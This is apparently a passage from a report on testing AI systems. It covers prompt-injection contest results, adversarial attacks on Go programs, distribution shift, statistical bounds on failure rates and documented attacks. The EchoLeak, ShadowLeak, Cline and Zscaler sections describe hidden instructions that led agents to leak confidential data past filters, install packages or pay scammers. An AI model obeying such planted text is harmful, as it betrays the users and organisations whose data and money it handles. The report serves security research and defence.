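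The 2025 challenge showed the same pattern, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's contests, Zou said that 15 to 50 percent of attacks transfer between models. A company that runs agents on two different models therefore can't count on one resisting an attack that works on the other. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will also overestimate its resistance.

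Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with almost no changes. In the 2026 contest, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote all 63, so a single skilled attacker can account for much of a contest's results. Attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies identified, but at 4.3 percent it was not far above the overall rate of 3.2 percent. A defence against that strategy alone would therefore not stop most successful attacks.

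### Government evaluations

In January 2025, NIST's US AI Safety Institute published an early government test of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection. The institute used the AgentDojo benchmark to attack an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest new attack that red-teamers wrote for this model succeeded 81 percent of the time. Because a model can respond differently to the same text, the institute also tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.

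Nine months later, Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between old and new attacks in their tests of twelve defences.

Since then, the institute's successor and the UK AI Security Institute have worked largely through Gray Swan's contests. The two institutes coordinated the judging in 2025, and staff from both helped write the 2026 paper and received its full data. Gray Swan has turned the indirect-injection contest into a series, with rounds in late 2025 and in the first quarter, April, June, July and August of 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists as partners the UK institute and the American one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

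### Repeated attempts

If an attack has a 1 percent success rate, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100), assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, for two reasons that have opposite effects on this probability.

The formula overstates the average success rate over repeated attempts because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average success rate on the first attempt is 1 percent. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak scenario and none of the others, so the average is about 10 percent, not the 63 percent the formula gives.

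In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. The chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose to 78.6 percent over 200 attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, that figure would have reached 79 percent after eight attempts, so some scenarios must have been far harder to break than others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. No attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment.

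Attackers also learn, which makes the formula too optimistic. In the test by Kurakin and colleagues, teams of agents broke 13 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon in the first 150 attempts and 21 more in at most 170 further attempts. At a constant rate, the later attempts would have broken about 13. The rate rose even though it should have dropped, since the easiest scenarios are broken first. The rise was probably due to the agents sharing notes and building on their best attempts.

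An average over scenarios also matters less when an attacker can choose the target, since the attacker in the example above would pick the weak scenario. Successful attacks also tend to keep working. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

### Figures in recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results from two attackers. GPT-Red's indirect attacks failed in 99.79 percent of attempts against Astra, up from 96.23 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. Its direct attacks on Astra failed in 99.99 percent of attempts. Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks recorded in its contests of early 2026. It estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0 percent for Sol.

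The success rate of indirect attacks therefore fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test and about threefold on Gray Swan's. A likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model had been trained against attacks like those in OpenAI's test, whereas people wrote Gray Swan's attacks. The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference. If the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 0.6 percent per attempt for Astra and 2.1 percent for Sol, still only a 3.5-fold fall.

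OpenAI says that Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" (a saved version of the model) of Astra. This description leaves unclear how much of the protection came from training and how much from software outside the model.

Another test in the card gave the model a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52 percent of runs, and Astra followed them in none. The test came from work on unwanted communication between agents, but message board text that diverts an agent from its user's task is also an indirect injection.

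Anthropic's models have had lower attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder reported the results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The table lists them beside OpenAI's.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

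Gray Swan collects new attacks in each round, so the July and September tests may have used different attacks. Comparisons among the Claude models are the most reliable. The Decoder also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 2 percent.

Google's figures vary most by attacker. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, say that recent Gemini models fail on less than 1 percent of the fixed, human-written attacks carried over from Gray Swan's arena. With Google's external defences switched off, the same researchers' agent teams broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34 percent of scenarios, revising their attacks up to 320 times per scenario.

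They also ran a small test with the defences on. GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts each. With the defences off, it had succeeded against the same model in 89 percent of the researchers' own scenarios within 150 attempts. The defences may explain some of this difference, but the attacker also had more attempts in the test without them, and its goals in that test were mostly harmless.

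### Whether robustness has risen with capability

The leading developers' models have become much harder to hijack since 2025. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The change was larger still between Anthropic's models of early 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of that model's system card, gives these attack success rates:

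| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

But greater capability does not by itself make a model more robust. In the table, Opus 4.6 did worse than Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to a smaller and cheaper line of models. In the previous generation, Opus did better, with rates of 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 and 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 in the 2026 contest. Among OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, indirect attacks succeeded most often against the strongest, Sol, at 3.77 percent, compared with 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)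 for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

Across the 13 models in the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between attack success and scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly more robust in the 2025 challenge.

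Robustness seems to depend mainly on how much a developer trains for it. Kimi K3 and two other recent open models do well on standard capability tests, but Kurakin and colleagues successfully attacked each of them in 99 percent of scenarios. A developer's newer model can also be more robust than its predecessors in one setting but not in another. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

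### Comparing the figures

A comparison between models is fair when one tester runs the same attacks on every model, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards. The rankings within each Gray Swan contest come close to this, as do the tables in which a developer retests its own older models. Figures from different system cards usually don't. Even a single model's failure rate can vary widely with the test. Astra's is 0.21 percent per attempt against GPT-Red and 8.5 percent over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark.

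It is uncertain how much models improved between the two large contests. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 27.1 percent in 2025 to 3.2 percent in 2026, but the 2026 attackers also had to conceal their actions, had only one turn, and faced stricter counting. Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks recorded against their own models, so a later model's score on the arena's attacks may partly reflect training on similar text. Such training is useful protection, but it makes the score a weaker guide to how the model would handle new attacks.

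These rates also don't give the probability of a breach in a real deployment, as TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's results. That probability also depends on how often attackers try, what the agent has permission to do and what other software might block an attack. Gray Swan has started a three-week bounty on indirect injection against "production agent harnesses", the software that companies actually wrap around their models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, whose publisher is one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

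## Testing for inputs nobody anticipated

The attackers in the last section searched for text that would make a model do something they had chosen. Edge cases can occur without an attacker, and testers have to look for them without knowing what they are. A system's usual performance is little help in finding them, because even a program far better than any human can fail on an input that a beginner would handle.

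### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose neural network it could query but not inspect. The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attack won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, and the same attack lost all 1,000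 games.

Another attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99 percent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 percent when KataGo used ten million steps per move.

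The attacking program otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. Ordinary games seldom test for it because such rings are rare.

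In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two repairs that were more thorough. One trained KataGo over nine rounds, and in each round an attacker found a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines both teams' results.

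| Repair | Earlier attack won | New attack won | Search steps per move against new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | – | 97% | 4,096 |
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 96% | 4,096 |
| Training on rings, to May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 4,096 |
| Training on rings, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on rings, to May 2024 | – | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | under 5% | 42% | 65,536 |
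| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

Some of the earlier attacks faced KataGo with a smaller search, so the two columns are not exactly comparable. Each repair largely stopped earlier attacks but failed against an attacker trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that human players would find no harder to defend against. A different kind of attack got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps.

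The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, an attacker trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power won 81 percent of games at 512 search steps, but a version of the attacker trained for longer won only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, but in their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

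A later design alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Ju, Wu and colleagues tested this design in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper, by starting games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The ring attacker beat their network 24 percent of the time and a purely convolutional one 70 percent of the time. But they did not retrain the attacker against the new network, and the earlier repairs had also looked effective until someone retrained the attacker against them.

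### Irrelevant text and language models

Language models can also fail on inputs that would not trouble a person. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made of random letters, before questions from four standard tests. The words carried no information, so ideally they would have had no effect. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4.

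Accuracy on individual questions changed much more. The researchers asked each question 20 times with the invented words and 20 times without. Δᵢ is the resulting change in the share of correct answers to question i. Gains and losses cancel out in the average change over N questions, (1/N) Σ Δᵢ, so the researchers also calculated instability, (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|, which ignores the direction of each change, and the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The table gives results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

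| Model | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Choosing the worst tenth of questions after seeing the results exaggerates the loss, because some scores are low by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this exaggeration from the runs without invented words and subtracted it.

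The affected questions differed from model to model, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. A developer therefore cannot use one model's failures to predict which questions another will get wrong. A question's ambiguity did not help predict the change either. Changes tended to be somewhat larger when a model was already unsure of its answer, but they were about as likely to be improvements as losses.

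These models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but adding more did not remove the worst losses. At the high reasoning setting, the model largely stopped making calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem.

Distractions do more harm when they look relevant, as real ones often do. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of distracting material to 11 tests: a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a misleading passage written to seem relevant to the question. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with unrelated chats and 48.0 with misleading passages. On a simulated customer service task for a shop, an unrelated chat cut its score from 74.8 to 40.0.

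The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80 percent, comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini's largest drop was 38 percent. Lee and colleagues also used the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. With an ordinary average, Gemini's drop would still be large, at about 29 percent.

Tools improved the models' results on clean inputs but worsened results on inputs with distractions, because the agents treated misleading material as evidence and carried it into later steps. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the models reasoned for longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that some reasoning helped. The type of distraction may explain the difference, since a model can build an argument on a misleading passage but hardly on random letters. Harder questions may also cause both longer reasoning and more errors.

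### Robots in changed conditions

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) is a benchmark that tests how robot control models cope with distribution shift. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best models now succeed almost every time. In one task, the robot has to pick up a can of alphabet soup and put it in a basket. Models still made the grasping movement when the researchers removed the can, and reached for its usual place when the researchers moved it. Their movements hardly changed when the instruction was replaced with meaningless tokens.

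The benchmark includes 22 kinds of change made before a task begins, such as a different camera position, and 20 made while the robot is working, such as moving the basket. The researchers tested 17 models on eight tasks. Success rates were 64 to 98 percent under the original conditions. They fell by 25 to 42 percentage points when changes were made before the task, and by 17 to 33 points when changes were made during it.

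Scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict which model would perform best when conditions changed during a task. FastWAM's success rate fell from 97.8 to 70.1 percent, while π0.5's fell from 93.3 to 73.8 percent.

As with KataGo, training on one set of difficulties did not help much with others. The benchmark includes two versions of a model called OpenVLA-OFT, one of which was also trained on variations from an earlier robustness benchmark. With changes made before the task began, the version with the extra training succeeded 59.2 percent of the time and the other 59.3 percent. With changes made during the task, the figures were 63.8 and 64.3 percent.

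### Why unfamiliar inputs cause errors

Training adjusts a model until it does well on the training data, but several rules can fit that data equally well. If the soup can is always in the same place, "reach for the can" and "reach for that place" produce the same movements. The developer intends the first rule, but the model may learn the second if it is easier. The two rules give different results only when someone moves the can. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* notes that its examples do not prove that the robots had memorised positions, but they are what this explanation would predict.

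KataGo probably has a similar problem. It has to judge whether a group of stones is safe, and a rule that works for ordinary groups can fail for rings. Few rings appear in self-play, so training does little to correct the rule. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may also discourage exploration, because the opponent always has the same strengths and weaknesses as the program. Their transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design is the only cause.

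The mathematics of distribution shift separates several ways in which this can happen. Let x be an input, y the correct answer, p(x) how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of shift:

- **Covariate shift** changes p(x) but not p(y|x). A delivery robot trained in summer meets snow, but a kerb is still a kerb.
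- **Label shift** changes how common each answer is. During an epidemic, for example, far more of the patients with a cough have the disease.
- **Concept shift** changes p(y|x) itself. If a city turns a street into a one-way street, the manoeuvre that was correct last week is now wrong.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) also distinguishes between inputs from a region the model has never seen and inputs in which a misleading pattern from the training data changes or reverses. Snow is an example of the first kind for the delivery robot, and the moved can is an example of the second. More varied training data can help with both, but it can't prepare a model for a concept shift that happens after training.

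An average score hides these errors if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 0.1 percent of the inputs in a test are unfamiliar, and two models do equally well on the rest. A model that gets every unfamiliar input wrong will score only 0.1 percentage points lower than one that gets them all right, and few developers would notice a difference that small.

### How much failure-free testing shows

Testers can still put a limit on how often a system fails, even if they have never seen it fail. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

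(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the system fails less than about 1 percent of the time.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

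That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person died, the same calculation would require about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision would require the cars to be involved in about a hundred deaths.

Testing for less serious events takes far less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse. A company could use this result as a guide to deaths, but only if whatever prevents ordinary injuries also prevents fatal crashes. A car might avoid almost every minor collision in slow traffic and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry on a motorway.

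### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

A record of past trips also contains information about events that are missing from it. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n₁ kinds of event occurred exactly once in n trips, the chance that the next trip brings a new kind is approximately

n₁/n

Suppose a company logs the most unusual event of each trip, if there was one. After 10,000 trips, 40 kinds of event have occurred exactly once, such as a horse on a slip road or a mattress falling off a van. The Good-Turing estimate is 40/10,000, or a 0.4 percent chance that the next trip brings a kind of event not in the log.

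We can see why this works by removing one trip from the log. Its event would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 trips if no other trip had an event of that kind. This is true of 40 of the 10,000 trips, or 0.4 percent, so the next trip should have about a 0.4 percent chance of producing a new kind of event.

With a 0.4 percent chance per trip of meeting a new kind of event, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could meet up to about 40 new kinds the next day. The number falls as the log grows, but more slowly if very many rare kinds remain than if only a few kinds are left.

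New events are not necessarily dangerous. If none of the 10,000 trips ended in a failure, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate at no more than about 0.03 percent, including failures caused by new kinds of event. Since the estimated chance of a new event on a trip is 0.4 percent, this suggests that at most about one new event in 13 leads to a failure. That limit may be low enough for minor faults, but it is far too high for fatal ones, and the company would need many more trips to lower it.

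The estimate also depends on how the company sorts events into kinds. If it counts a horse, a cow and a sheep as three kinds, more kinds will have occurred only once than if it counts them all as animals on the road. The categories should reflect differences that matter to the vehicle, but testers may not know what those are. KataGo's developers probably would not have given rings their own category before someone used one to beat the program.

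### When the bounds fail

Both calculations assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, that the system stays the same, and that the trials are independent. Ten thousand trips along the same streets in one dry week provide much less information than ten thousand trips spread across a country and a year.

The source of a model's inputs often changes. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a million real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned small open models on prompts from one period, place or user group and tested them on prompts from another. In direct comparisons, these models lost to models fine-tuned on matching prompts 73 percent of the time on average, and 88 percent of the time when the training and test prompts came from different user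 groups. The percentages measure how often a judging model preferred the other answer, not how far accuracy fell, and the effect may be smaller in large models with broader training.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, compares robustness under distribution shift to "monitoring a dynamical system" rather than certifying a fixed one. A developer could apply this idea by continuing to log new kinds of event after release and watching whether the Good-Turing estimate rises. A rise would suggest that conditions have changed and the old test results no longer apply.

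Updates to the system cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained on an early version of KataGo worked poorly on later ones, and an attack on the latest version worked poorly on the early one, which suggests that each version has its own weaknesses. Strictly speaking, a company that changes its driving software after 200 million miles has to start counting again. It can argue that a small change leaves most behaviour unchanged, but then its confidence rests partly on that argument.

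The bounds also don't protect against an attacker who chooses the input, because they limit only the average failure rate. If a Go program misjudges one position in a billion, an opponent who knows how to reach such a position can still win nearly every game.

### How safety engineers deal with unknown hazards

Engineers in other fields have long had to approve products without knowing everything that could go wrong. The car industry's standard for this problem is ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers hazards that arise when no component has broken but the design or its sensors cannot cope with a situation, such as when a car brakes for a stop sign on the back of a truck. It does not cover deliberate attacks.

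ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Check that the vehicle still handles them | Change the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive |
| **Unknown** | No harm, but no evidence of safety either | Search for them so that they become known |

The aim is to shrink both unsafe groups as far as is reasonable. If a test driver reports the truck with the stop sign, that scenario moves from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe. The developer might then program the car to ignore signs that move with the traffic. Once tests confirm that this works, and that the car still stops at real signs, the scenario counts as known and safe.

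Nobody can list the unknown unsafe scenarios, so a developer has to argue that few enough remain. The 3/n rule can put an upper bound on how often they cause harm, as long as its assumptions hold. The Good-Turing estimate counts new events whether or not they are dangerous, so it covers unknown safe and unknown unsafe scenarios together. A developer can also analyse each sensor's weaknesses and identify the conditions that would trigger them. For example, low sun, wet roads and white vehicles might be harmless separately but blind a camera together.

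The method suits driving because engineers can describe most scenarios with a limited vocabulary of roads, weather, vehicles and people. It is harder to apply to an office assistant that reads email, because the inputs can concern any subject and the same request may be safe for one user and harmful for another. Developers can make the task easier by limiting the assistant to a few kinds of work, as the confinement designs described earlier do for security.

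Such restrictions, like NIST's clause on knowledge limits, work only if something detects when the system has left the known conditions. There are mathematical limits on how reliably any program can detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Simulation and generated tests

Simulation lets developers test dangerous situations without hurting anyone, and test rare ones as often as they like. They can then correct for having made them common. If a scenario x has probability p(x) on real roads and q(x) in the simulation, each simulated failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate from n simulated trips is

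(1/n) Σ fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if trip i failed and 0 if it did not. This is known as importance sampling.

Suppose one real trip in 1,000 involves ice, and a developer puts ice in half of 10,000 simulated trips. If the car crashes on 50 of the 5,000 icy trips and on none of the others, each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one crash in 100,000 trips. On real roads, the developer would need about 100,000 trips to see one such crash.

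The correction requires a good estimate of how common each scenario is, and it can't account for a scenario that nobody put into the simulation. If the simulated ice is less slippery than real ice, the result will be precise but wrong.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by reusing real recordings. *ControlledShifts* (2026) builds tests for models that predict how other road users will move. It describes each recorded scenario by a chosen set of features, removes the most unusual scenarios from the training data and uses them for testing. The test scenarios are therefore realistic and new to the model, but they are limited to situations that someone has recorded.

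Generated tests can cover situations that nobody has recorded. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, cites a tool that adds website and network failures to existing tests, and another that alters a site's interface to simulate changes over time. Such tests need checking because a program can easily generate an impossible task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reviewed its 1,648 altered tasks in six rounds, which involved watching more than 82 hours of video.

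A developer can also train a program to search for failures, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Training this program took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo, and the attacker found a flaw that people had missed in years of public use. This kind of search needs a clear definition of failure, such as a lost game or a collision. It is harder to apply to medical or legal advice, where an expert may have to read each answer to decide whether it is wrong.

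Finding a failure by search does not show how often it would occur in normal use. The ring attack won almost every game, but ordinary players had hardly ever encountered the flaw it exploited. A developer who finds such a flaw in a car or an office assistant would still need to estimate how often users will encounter it and whether anyone has a reason to trigger it deliberately.

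## Attacks recorded on systems in use

Reports of "real-world" attacks on AI systems cover very different events. In some, researchers attack live products to prove that a flaw exists, usually without harming anyone. In others, researchers search the web for planted instructions but don't know whether any AI system has followed them. Only a few reports describe attacks that reached people outside a test.

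### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this information by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, its search may bring up this email along with confidential documents. The model receives everything as one text and follows the attacker's instructions. It puts the most sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The chat window loads the image without the employee having to click on anything, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

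Microsoft had safeguards against each stage of such an attack, but Aim found a way past all of them.

| Safeguard | How the attack passed it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email read like a request to the employee, not to an AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | The link used a less common format that the filter missed |
| A browser rule against loading images from unknown sites | The request went through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list |

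The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

EchoLeak, which targeted Microsoft Copilot, was the first known attack on an AI agent that required no click, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. It worked because Copilot mixed outsiders' text with internal documents and could send data out through its answers, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

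Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove images and the overlooked link format from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Filtering links blocks one way for data to leave but does not stop the model from following planted text.

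Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that used EchoLeak, so EchoLeak is a demonstration, even though Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, but both scores measure what an attacker could have done.

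The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Hidden text in an email made the tool search a Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The data left from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own machines might have seen nothing.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

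Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026) that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways over about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can work with a user's email and documents.

The extension waited for the user to click before it started one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click was genuine. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

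This attack is harder to start than one that needs only an email, because the victim would first have to install a malicious extension. Claude received what looked like a genuine request from its user, so the attack did not need to persuade the model, and training it to resist planted text would not have helped. Confinement can fail in the same way, because it relies on ordinary code to decide which requests are genuine.

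### The Cline package

An attack on Cline, an open-source programming assistant, reached outside users. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent to sort the bug reports and other issues that people file on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent had permission to run commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's title could hijack the agent. In *Clinejection* (2026), he says he reported this privately to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company, without success. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day.

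By then, someone else had already exploited the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to an issue filed on 28 January, with an instruction in its title for the agent to install a package before continuing. The attacker had apparently copied the idea from a public repository where Khan was testing it. Bargury concludes that the package altered stored files that Cline's nightly release process later loaded, and that this exposed the secret tokens Cline uses to publish software. The attacker deleted some of the code, so part of this account is inference.

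Cline then tried to cancel the stolen tokens but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, the attacker used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It was available for eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Automated systems may have made some of these downloads, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

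The altered version of Cline's program installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. The rest of the program was unchanged. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. A criminal with the same access could have installed software that steals passwords.

Cline's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's 2026 contest. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, the model installed his package every time. One possible reason is that installing a tool looks like a normal part of a programming task. The contestants also had to hide their attacks from a user, while Cline's agent worked unattended.

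The injection let the attacker in, but older kinds of mistake made the damage possible. The token for test releases could also publish finished ones, and the release process relied on files that the agent could change. Khan recommended removing the agent's ability to run commands or edit files, which would have limited what it could do, whatever an issue's title contained.

### Web pages that ask agents to pay

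In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described a website that posed as documentation for a Python programming library. According to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, hidden text on the page told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. An agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the scammer. The page showed human visitors the same payment options.

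Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and tested it on the page using 26 different models. The agent paid when running on four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in a sealed environment with no real money.

There is no evidence that anyone's agent has paid this scammer. The cryptocurrency account had received money, but SC Media reported that none of the payments matched the amount on the page. Zscaler, which sells a product that detects such pages, nevertheless wrote that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact".

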